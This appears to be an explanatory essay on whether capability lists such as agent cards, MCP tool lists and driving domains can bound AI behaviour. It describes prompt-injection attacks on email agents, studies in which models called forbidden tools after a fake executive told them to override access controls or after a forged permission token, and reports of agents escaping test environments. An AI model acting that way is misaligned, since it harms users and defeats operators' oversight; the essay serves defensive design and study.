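# Can a list of capabilities bound what an open-ended AI system does?

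## What a capability declaration claims

A capability declaration is a finite list of what an AI system can perceive or do. Some are prose documents, and others are data files for software to read. Developers publish them alongside their models, regulators ask for them before granting permits, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) fetch one another's lists to decide where to send a job. People often want to learn from the list what the system will *not* do. For instance, a company that connects a weather tool to its chatbot assumes the tool will not delete files.

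With conventional software the assumption is often sound, because programmers wrote each operation and can check the code against the list. It is harder to justify for trained systems, because their responses come from training rather than line-by-line instructions, and many of them accept any photograph or sentence as input. An open-ended learned system is a trained system whose designers did not specify all its possible inputs and behaviours. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether a finite list can bound such a system. A bound here is a justified claim that behaviour stays within a stated set, either always or with a stated probability.

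### The main kinds of declaration

The simplest declaration is the class list of an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed set. Classifiers for the ImageNet challenge, a computer-vision competition that ran from 2010 to 2017, choose among 1,000 labels, which include zebra but not giraffe. A standard classifier assigns probabilities that sum to one across these labels, so it still gives a photograph of a giraffe one of them.

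For a driverless car, the declaration is an operational design domain (ODD), the listed conditions in which the maker intends the car to drive itself. These lists vary widely in scope. In May 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles listed the robotaxi company Zoox's domain as clear conditions, light rain and fog, at up to 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 in San Francisco. In an August statement, its competitor Waymo (2026) described a domain that covers all speed limits and all roadway types, from freeways to parking lots and driveways.

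Developers of general-purpose models more often write a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a whole deployed system. In its model card for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with text, OpenAI puts every deployed use out of scope and advises users to keep to English. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, because a user can type in any label and the model will score the picture against it.

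The two remaining kinds are files for machines. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for describing software tools to language models, which choose which tools to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, with the one-line description "Get current weather information for a location" and a schema that requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code. Similarly, an agent card is a file in which an operator lists a whole agent's skills so that other agents can find it and send it work. The sample card in the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a fictional route planner with two skills, finding driving routes in live traffic and drawing custom maps.

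### Floor and ceiling

A reader can take any of these lists as a floor or as a ceiling. As a floor, the route planner's card means that the agent can do at least the two things listed, so it will produce a route to San Francisco airport without tolls if asked. As a ceiling, the card means that the agent can do at most those two things, so it will not write an essay or pass the user's home address to a stranger. Only the ceiling bounds behaviour, because a floor allows any further behaviour, harmful or not.

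Publishers of agent cards mostly intend them to state the minimum that an agent can do. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *AgentCard* tells clients to trust that a skill on the card "can be reliably performed". Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol's specification is more cautious, calling skills "largely a descriptive concept" that covers behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. Neither wording rules out behaviours that the card doesn't list. An early roadmap for the A2A Protocol proposed a method for asking an agent about "unsupported or unanticipated skills", which would be pointless if the card were complete.

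A field in the same file can nonetheless set a real limit. Agent cards have a separate field for technical features such as push notifications, which are messages an agent sends when a task's status changes. If the card does not declare them, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) calls this field "a promise, not a wish list" but describes the example requests under each skill as closer to product copy than to documentation.

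Regulators tend to want a declaration to set both a ceiling on what a system does and a floor for what it can do. Rules that the California DMV (2025) proposed would set a ceiling by having each manufacturer name its operating domain and certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. But a domain that includes every type of road rules out very little, and recent trouble with Waymo's cars concerned the floor. On November 11, 2026, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after vehicles had repeatedly driven into active work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Freeways had been on the company's list in August, but listing them did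 not establish that the cars could cope with whatever they might meet there.

Testing supports the two readings unequally. A system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, but a system that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with poor elicitation, meaning the testers' choice of prompts, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. They argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

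### The formal claim and its grounds

Let X be the set of inputs the system may receive, and for each input x, let f(x) be the set of behaviours the system can produce. Let B be the set of everything the system can do, which is the union of f(x) over all x in X. Let D be the set of declared behaviours.

The floor is the claim that the system can produce everything on the list, or D ⊆ B. The ceiling is the claim that it produces nothing off the list, or B ⊆ D, which means that f(x) ⊆ D for every x in X. Either can hold without the other. A single off-list behaviour refutes the ceiling, but cases that stay on the list prove it only if they exhaust X or some further argument covers the rest. An operating domain is slightly different because it lists inputs rather than behaviours. It specifies a subset C of X, and the claim is that the car drives acceptably for every x in C. This leaves open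 what the car does when conditions drift out of C without anyone noticing.

The level of detail in D also matters. If the only entry for a chatbot is "produces text", then B ⊆ D is true but uninformative. The ImageNet classifier has a milder form of the same problem. Its output is always one of the 1,000 labels, but its users care whether it answers "zebra" only when there is a zebra, and they can't determine that from the class list.

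The claim that B ⊆ D can be supported in three ways. One is logical proof, which derives the claim from how the system works. This is easy for the classifier because the program has 1,000 output slots, so no picture can make it return a 1,001st label. Proofs of more interesting properties need a precise mathematical description of both the behaviour and the inputs, and nobody has one for "gives safe advice" or "any street scene".

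A capability declaration can also rest on enforcement, a check outside the learned system that blocks any operation not on the list. An MCP server enforces a list of tool names. If a language model calls a tool that the server does not offer, the server returns an "unknown tool" error, whatever led the model to call it. The check does not cover what a listed tool does once it runs. MCP also lets tool developers attach annotations, such as a statement that a tool only reads data, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned in a March post that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. For a guarantee, the project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running the tool in an isolated environment.

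The remaining ground is statistical evidence, which supports a weaker claim than B ⊆ D, namely that the probability of an off-list behaviour is at most some small number ε. If testers run n independent trials and the true rate is ε, the chance of seeing no off-list behaviour is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once ε exceeds roughly 3/n. So 3,000 trials without an off-list behaviour support a rate below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, provided that inputs in later use come from the same source as the test inputs.

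For a language model on its own, the weaker claim may be the only one that can be made. The model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution that gives every candidate some chance, however small. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely candidates, B in principle includes every text within the length limit, so no informative D can contain it.

### What a missing entry means

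Whether a capability list sets an upper limit depends on how we treat what it omits. In logic, under the closed-world assumption, we treat a capability as absent if it is neither on the list nor implied by it, while under the open-world assumption we treat it as unknown.

An airline timetable invites the closed-world rule. If it shows no Tuesday flight from Oslo to Lisbon, a traveller can conclude that the airline has no such flight. A doctor's notes call for the open-world rule. If they do not mention penicillin, the patient may still be allergic to it, and a careful nurse asks. The difference lies in how each list came about. The airline decides which flights to run and then publishes its decision, so the timetable is complete more or less by construction. The doctor records what has come to light so far, and the allergy exists whether or not anyone has found it. (Even in pure logic the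 closed-world rule has its failures, and can turn a consistent set of statements into a contradictory one.)

AI systems contain both sorts of list. A server's menu of tools is like the timetable, because the operator decides which calls the server will accept. A trained model's abilities are closer to the allergies, because training produces them and developers discover them afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes, as one of the limits of testing, that models sometimes have capabilities the research community is unaware of.

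A program that reads a declaration needs a rule for handling what the declaration leaves out. MCP uses worst-case defaults. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that it can change things, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat, and is in contact with outside parties. This combines the open-world assumption with a rule for acting under it. The MCP project acknowledges that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

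### The model and the deployed system

B also depends on whether the system means the bare model, which is the trained network alone, or the deployed system, which adds prompts, tools, permissions and filters. The two can differ enormously in what they can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then put the same model, without retraining it, inside new scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's attempts and gives it tools. The score rose to 71% with a single attempt and to 100% with several. A declaration based on the first result would have been accurate for the original setup but would have badly understated what the model could do with the new scaffolding.

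Tools can also combine into abilities that none of their descriptions mention. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read content from untrusted sources, and send messages out. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a calendar invitation can then get the agent to collect the private data and send it off, even if every tool matches its description. The Model Context Protocol project treats risk as a property of the whole session, since users routinely mix tools from several servers and no server's author can foresee the combination.

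Deployment can also shrink B. An operator who removes the tool for sending email removes that behaviour, even if the model can still write emails. A claim that B ⊆ D therefore needs to specify the configuration and date it covers. Under the Model Context Protocol standard, a server's list of tools may change over time and vary with the caller's permissions.

There are three views on what a capability declaration can guarantee. The first is that a list does bound behaviour if something outside the learned system enforces it, because the model then cannot act on any hidden abilities. The second is that no list can bound an open-ended system, because the people who write it cannot foresee every input the system will meet or all the harm that permitted actions can do. The third is that developers should stop treating lists as guarantees and publish measured probabilities of failure instead. Much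 of the disagreement is about whether the behaviour that matters passes through a point where a check can stop it. For example, an enforced list of tools controls which emails an agent can send far better than it controls what the agent writes in them. The case for probabilities depends on whether test inputs resemble later ones, and on whether a small stated chance of failure is acceptable when a single failure could be grave.

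## The view that an enforced list can bound behaviour

Security engineers have long had to run programs they do not trust. They can do this without understanding the program, by placing a check that allows only listed operations between the program and whatever it could affect. Many designers of AI agents now do the same with language models.

### The argument and its premises

A language model on its own only produces text. When it works as an agent, other software picks out the parts of the text that request a tool, known as tool calls, and runs them. The check sits between the request and the tool. The argument that it bounds behaviour has four premises:

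1. Every effect that the model has on the outside world comes from a tool call that goes through the check.
2. The check lets a call through only if the operation is on the list.
3. Each listed operation has only the effects that its entry states.
4. The model cannot alter the check, the list or the records that the check consults.

Suppose an effect e occurs. A tool call must have caused it, and the check must have allowed that call, so the operation o that the call requested is on the list. Since o has only its stated effects, e is one of them. Let L be the list and eff(o) the set of effects o can have across all permitted inputs. Every effect then lies in the union of eff(o) over all o in L. This union is the declared set D, so B ⊆ D for the part of B that passes through the check.

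The derivation does not depend on the model's training or abilities. Its great advantage over testing is that it therefore holds even for a model that has undiscovered abilities or is trying to do harm.

The premises fit digital tools best, because a gate can't block physical conditions, such as fog, that affect a driverless car. The conclusion also doesn't cover text shown to the user on screen, because showing it requires no tool call.

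The reasoning goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for protecting data on shared computers. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. They also advised designers to refuse access by default and grant it only by explicit permission. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

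Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" to computing in 1966, according to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. They meant a permission rather than an ability. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not change it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot name an object that is not there. This design makes the list an upper limit on what the program can do.

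*AGENTCAP* (2026) applies the idea to current agents. A gate decides whether to authorise each tool call, and a separate gateway verifies the resulting capability before it forwards the call. On AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of attacks against agents, the system lowered the attack success rate for every model tested and reduced it to zero for GPT-5.4.

A list written into the model's instructions does not satisfy the premises, because the model decides whether to comply. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested two small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 tasks that tempted them to use tools outside their role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent refund of $5,000. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, the models chose a forbidden tool in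 4% to 37% of tasks, depending on the model. Uppala then put a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the models and the tools. The proxy hid the forbidden tools and rejected any call to them, and the rate fell to zero. The percentages would change with newer models, but the rate with the proxy would stay at zero because the proxy blocks every forbidden call.

A permission token pasted into a prompt is likewise only advisory, according to *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026). With a forged record in context, GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden call in every trial and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. A check outside the model that requires a valid token would stop the call whichever model attempted it.

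### An email assistant, with and without a shell

For example, an email assistant might be permitted only to read the inbox, draft messages, and send messages to saved contacts. A check enforces the last limit by rejecting any recipient who is not in the user's address book.

Suppose a stranger's email tricks the model into trying to delete the user's files and forward the latest bank statement to the stranger's address. The files are safe however much the model knows about deleting files, because no listed operation deletes anything. The bank statement isn't sent either, because the check rejects the address. But if the mail program automatically saves everyone who writes in as a contact, the check will accept the stranger's address.

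The list does not limit what the assistant writes in its messages or how many it sends. As long as each recipient is a saved contact, the assistant can send a colleague false sales figures, accept a contract on the user's behalf, paste a medical letter into a note to the user's employer, or send the same note a thousand times.

An operator can tighten an entry on the list. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to a colleague named Alice, once. The check requires the message body to come from a tool that extracts approved fields, and the address to come from a designated directory. It deducts the single permitted attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt counts. The agent cannot send the raw report or try a second time, and these limits work largely because the model no longer writes the message.

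Even so, the rules are easy to get wrong, and Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Without the rule about where the body comes from, the agent could send Alice any unrelated public text. With that rule, it could still run the approved tool on an attacker's document and send her the result, until the policy's writer added another rule specifying which document the tool must read.

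Many jobs need free text, where a check on tool calls helps much less. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares every tool call with rules written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. In tests on customer-service, travel and other agents, attacks whose harm lay in the wording of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the check and 41.0% without it.

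Suppose the operator gives the email assistant a fourth operation, running a shell command. A command shell is a program that carries out typed instructions, such as copying a folder or downloading a file. One short command can delete the user's files. Another can get around the rule about saved contacts, either by sending the bank statement to the stranger through a different mail program or by adding the stranger to the address book. If the check runs under the same user account as the shell, a command may be able to rewrite the list or switch off the check.

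The check worked correctly until that last step, since every call was on the list. But eff(shell) contains almost everything the user's account can do, and so does any union that includes it, so adding the shell alone to the list removes nearly all of the bound.

LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it cannot work out what they will do. Of the calls it stopped during attacks, 13% were to tools whose effects it could not model. *Agentao* (2026) describes a permission mode that is less strict than LeanGuard. The agent can make controlled edits to files but needs a person to confirm broad shell or network actions. The bound then depends on whether that person understands the command.

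An engineer can also move the check to the operating system and let shell commands change only the files in one folder. The shell can then stay on the list, but the entry that bounds behaviour is the operating system's permission to change that folder.

An entry is narrow enough if the worst use it permits is acceptable. Because the argument rests on no assumptions about the model, the operator has to assume that the model will put each operation to that use. Somebody must therefore be able to say what the operation can do for every input the check would accept, and those effects must not include the outcome that the list is meant to prevent. "Run a shell command" is too broad for almost any purpose. "Send to a saved contact" is narrow enough for an operator who worries about deleted files, but not for one who worries about libel.

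Narrow entries can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, depending on how well they fit the job. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools for a set of retail, airline and telecom tasks. Agents without a check enforcing these rules carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it carried out none. Agents that received an explanation for each refused call completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for agents without the check. This difference could be due to chance.

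In a second set of tests, the check let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many tasks required changing a record. In the telecom part of those tests, where few tasks required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

### Frameworks and safety cases

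Some organisations use a list of capabilities to decide which safeguards a system needs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a method in which developers declare what their agent can do, and a register maps each capability to risks and each risk to controls. One of the paper's hypothetical systems, Researcher, searches the web and writes reports. Its three capabilities are planning, conversation and internet access. The risks linked to these capabilities, plus those common to all agents, total 38. Ten of them meet the company's thresholds for impact and likelihood, and these require 17 controls.

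Another hypothetical system, Vibe Coder, builds web applications for people who cannot program. It has seven capabilities, including running code and managing systems, and 48 risks to assess, of which 25 pass. The difference is partly due to its company's lower threshold for likelihood. The method directs effort towards the riskier system, but the list doesn't restrain either system. If Vibe Coder's developers forget to declare that it runs code, nobody will consider the matching controls, so Khoo and colleagues have a central team audit the declarations.

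Other designers use lists to check whether a plan is feasible before anything runs. In Rodríguez-Sánchez, Ruiz-Zafra and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Declarative Agentic Layer for Intelligent Agents in MCP-Based Server Ecosystems*, each operation has declared inputs and outputs, and may have preconditions. To book a restaurant, the planner finds an operation that turns a location, a date and a party size into a list of restaurants, and another that turns the list into a booking. It links the two before running either. If no server had declared a booking operation, the planner could not complete the plan, whereas a model working without this check might invent the missing step.

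*Capability Internet* (Wen, Li and Wu, 2026) proposes a similar check across organisations. Before choosing a provider for a step, a coordinator compares the provider's declared preconditions and effects with the task and the applicable policy. In the paper's wildfire example, the coordinator would dispatch response teams only if teams were available and it had the authority to send them. Neither proposal has been evaluated. Both also rely on operations doing what their entries state, but published tools do not always match their descriptions.

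Enforced lists also appear in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate claims based on constraints from claims based on capabilities. They recommend deductive reasoning for a system's architecture and controls, and weaker inference for test results. A safety case for the email assistant could take "the assistant cannot delete files" as its main claim and the four premises as supporting claims. The evidence would be the configuration, a review of the checking code, and tests in which engineers try to get forbidden calls past the checks.

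Lee and colleagues warn that AI systems rarely stay as they were when someone assessed them. Suppliers update models without notice, and operators add tools. New tools are the greater problem for a safety case that rests on enforcement, because the derivation still holds after a model update, but a new tool adds an entry to L and may, like the shell, make the list's other limits ineffective.

### Harmful combinations

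Critics object that permitted operations can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose one agent can read salary records but cannot publish anything, and another can post to the company's website but cannot read the records. Neither can publish salaries alone, but they can together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with two harmless capabilities that together yield a third, forbidden one. Checking each agent separately will never reveal what they can do in combination. Such dependencies are common. Spera found steps that needed several prerequisites at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks, though most of these steps are presumably harmless.

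One remedy is to check the combined list. A program starts with everything the agents can do, adds whatever those operations jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera shows that this is quick to compute. But the program must be given the rules for combining operations, so somebody must already have realised that reading records and posting to a website together allow salaries to leak.

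A check can also keep a record of earlier steps. In an experiment in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs by taking steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked how the steps combined prevented every case.

Even a guard with a complete record of the run misses some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but must not let the reasons the user is busy affect which times it offers. If the user is busy on Wednesday but free on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons, the assistant might offer Tuesday when Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is true and permitted, but someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from an offer of Thursday.

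An ordinary guard provably cannot catch this. Any single run could have come from an assistant that follows the rules, so a guard that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must let every run pass. To detect the violation, a guard has to compare runs in which only the hidden reason differs. None of the six guards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does so. A guard could instead block every offer made after the assistant has read the calendar, but the assistant would then be useless.

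The enforcement argument holds despite these results, since the scheduling assistant still cannot delete a file. But the results show that even if every operation on a list is acceptable, an operator cannot infer that everything an agent achieves with those operations will be acceptable.

### When the check fails

The check may also not work as this view assumes. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments, as Reuters reported that December. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system.

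Defenders of enforcement reply that a check can be far simpler than a model, and that engineers can prove properties of it. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only when the formal policy does. The proof does not cover the policy itself, which they drafted with a language model's help and corrected by hand, or the information the check receives. In one set of tests, another model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a purchase or a change, and it sometimes produced incorrect records of consent. LeanGuard then correctly applied its rules to false information. Similarly, Uppala's proxy offers no protection if an attacker steals the key that signs agents' credentials or plants malicious descriptions in the tool registry.

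If a check has a flaw, the model's abilities matter again, because a more capable model is more likely to find and exploit the flaw. So engineers often combine the check with what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. If the email assistant runs on a separate machine that holds none of the user's files, it cannot delete them through a faulty check unless it can also reach the machine that stores them.

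## The view that no list can bound an open-ended system

A check on tool calls does not cover the text a chatbot writes, such as a forged letter from a bank. Someone who wants a limit on what it can write may have only the declared list of capabilities to rely on, and may conclude that because forgery is not on the list, the model cannot do it.

On the view that no list can bound an open-ended system, it is never safe, however long the list, to infer that a system lacks a capability because the list omits it. One argument, from logic, is that this inference relies on an assumption about missing entries that a trained model does not satisfy. The other is that a list of parts is little guide to what the parts can do together.

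### The closed-world rule and its failures

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, stated the step exactly. His rule considers every simple statement that can be made in the database's vocabulary and adds the negation of each one the database does not prove. In symbols, the rule adds ¬P(c) to a database DB whenever DB ⊬ P(c), where ⊬ means "does not prove". A program then answers questions from the enlarged database.

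Suppose a register covers two agents, a and b. It states that a can delete files and that both agents can read them. The register doesn't prove that b can delete files, so the closed-world rule adds the statement that b cannot. Under the open-world assumption, b may or may not be able to delete files.

Reiter's reason for the rule was that recording every negative fact is impractical. In one of his examples, a school has four teachers and three students, and its database records four facts about who teaches whom. A full record would need eight more entries for who does not teach whom, and in larger databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. Capability declarations have this problem in an extreme form, since nobody could list everything a route planner cannot do. But Reiter noted that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", so a school that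 was unsure whether a teacher taught a certain student could not use it.

When knowledge is incomplete, a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. If someone sees agent b delete a file and adds P(b) to the register, the rule no longer yields ¬P(b). This can't happen in ordinary deduction, where whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Someone who applied the rule to the record of GPT-4 Turbo's first CyberSecEval 2 test would have concluded that the model lacked abilities it later showed with Project Naptime's scaffolding.

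Scientists often withdraw conclusions, so having to withdraw one is not a fatal objection by itself. But "agent b cannot delete files" sounds like a fact about the agent, when it depends on what the register happened to contain that day. If an operator relied on that conclusion to give agent b the only copy of some records, and the agent deleted them, correcting the register would not bring them back.

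The rule can also produce a contradiction. Let A mean that the first of two agents can delete files, and B that the second can. Suppose a log records that one of them deleted a file, but not which one, so the database contains only "A or B". Neither A nor B follows from the database, so the rule adds both not-A and not-B. The enlarged database implies both that at least one agent can delete files and that neither can. In 1982 the computer scientist Jack Minker proposed a more careful rule, which would leave both A and B undecided here.

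This second failure matters less for a plain list of skills. Reiter proved that the rule never makes a consistent database inconsistent if each entry contains at most one positive claim, which excludes entries such as "A or B". An agent card that only lists skills meets this condition. Contradictions become possible when somebody merges the cards with incident logs or test reports. Even without contradictions, the rule's conclusions can be false. Applied to a route planner's card, it implies that the agent cannot write an essay, although the agent may be able to.

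### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

A more diligent record-keeper could have avoided both failures, but diligence does not solve what McCarthy called the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed. For example, a traveller crossing a river in a rowboat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Someone can always think of another requirement, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

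McCarthy illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. An "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it, and the puzzle's wording rules out none of his suggestions or objections.

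McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is to assume that the only obstacles are those implied by the known facts. People who set and solve puzzles share this convention, so it works as a rule of inference within a puzzle. Outside puzzles, where someone who needed to cross a river would look for a bridge, McCarthy considered it weaker and called it "a rule of conjecture".

The qualification problem affects both readings of a capability list. On the floor reading, the route planner can find a route in live traffic provided that its traffic feed works, its map is current, the user's spelling is close enough, and so on without end. A driverless car's operating domain has the same weakness. This became clear in 2018, when a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

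Reading the list as a ceiling requires an even stronger assumption. If a model cannot write a forged letter, then nothing a user might try will get it to write one. The user could ask in Welsh, present the letter as a prop for a play, request it one sentence at a time, or train the model further. The declaration mentions none of these methods. Users have not agreed to treat unmentioned methods as unavailable, as people solving a puzzle do, and some attackers look for such methods for a living.

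Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested assigning probabilities to such possibilities. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider sea monsters, and usually do not set up the range of possibilities that probabilities would apply to. This reply is weaker against someone who measures how often a deployed system fails, because a count of failures includes those with causes nobody imagined.

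### From parts to wholes

Under Reiter's rule, a statement is treated as false only if the database cannot prove it, so the result depends on the database's rules of inference as well as its recorded facts. In his inventory example, the database records that the company Acme supplies a certain part, and a general rule states that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts. It follows that Acme supplies two widgets that no entry lists under its name. Without the general rule, the closed-world assumption would yield the false conclusion that Acme does not supply them.

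Readers of a capability declaration usually have the entries but no general rule for what the entries make possible together, and the number of possibilities grows very fast as sequences get longer. An agent with 20 listed operations can carry out ten in a row in 20¹⁰ ways, or about 10 trillion, without counting the different files and addresses it could supply at each step. A tester who checked a million sequences a second would need almost four months to check them all, and about 130 years for sequences of twelve.

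The list bounds these sequences in the sense that each consists entirely of listed operations, much as a typewriter's keys bound what a novelist can type. But the same keys can produce a thank-you note or a libel. Similarly, the same 20 operations can be combined into a useful sequence or one that leaks salaries. An enforced list is still useful because it rules out any effect that no sequence of its operations can produce.

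Spera's proof about harmful combinations needs only three capabilities. An auditor who maps capabilities as a chain, with each leading to the next on its own, will miss such a combination because the map cannot show that one capability requires two others at once.

### Skills that combine in a trained model

Tools at least have names, but some of a language model's skills may not. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that a language model has a large set of skills, but they do not need to know what those skills are. They write that scholars have named thousands of language skills and that well-trained models have "undoubtedly discovered many more that remain unnamed".

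Their theory treats language as a vast collection of short texts, each of which takes several randomly chosen skills to understand. Suppose a text reports that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A reader needs grammar, a grasp of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations to work out that "they" means the councillors. A model's competence at a skill is the share of test questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. Its competence at a pair of skills is the share it answers correctly about texts that require both.

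The argument then uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction errors and its size and training data. Under the law that Arora and Goyal use, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable errors. If texts are joined in pairs, each double text gives the model two chances to go wrong, so the larger model fails on double texts about as often as the smaller one failed on single texts. Double texts draw on pairs of skills as single texts draw on single skills, so the larger model is at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at individual skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

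Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is good at each one individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups and only 10¹³ tokens, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of the groups, and reading all of it would not give a complete list of what the model can do.

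Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the theory has limits. It assumes that texts mix skills at random, and it covers only texts of the kind the model trained on. A model may never learn some skills and many combinations of skills. The theory's guarantees are also only lower bounds on what a larger model can do, so they don't limit what else it can do.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction on the chatbots of the time. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each task, a program picked k skills and one topic at random, and the chatbot had to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. When k is 5, these two short lists allow about 7.9 billion possible tasks.

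In one task, GPT-4 had to write a passage about duelling that illustrated self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. It wrote about a duellist who boasts that victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground, and that any defeat would be due to uneven terrain. The researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves and took more than seven minutes on average.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, and people spot-checked the grades. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations that earned full marks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

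| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

To find out whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, Yu and colleagues estimated how many combinations its training text might have contained, using a public collection of web text as a stand-in. If a sentence has at most a 1.44% chance of showing a given skill and at most a 0.22% chance of showing a given topic, then 50 billion sentences would cover at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so more than a third of its five-skill successes and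 nearly all of its six-skill successes must have been new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested here, but these scores show that an ability can be discovered after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Yu and colleagues published their test that October, so no document issued at release could have included the result. Popular tests of the time did not predict it well either. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a widely used ranking of chatbot answers, yet it earned full marks on only 22% of three-skill combinations, compared with GPT-4's 68%.

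Further training can improve a model's ability to combine skills in ways that go well beyond its training examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on 13,957 texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one to three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then asked for combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic and physical knowledge. Success with three of these rose from 4% to 37% for one model and from 8% to 49% for the other. The first model also improved from 1% to 9% with four skills, although none of the training texts combined more than three. A developer who listed the combinations in those texts would have missed most of what changed.

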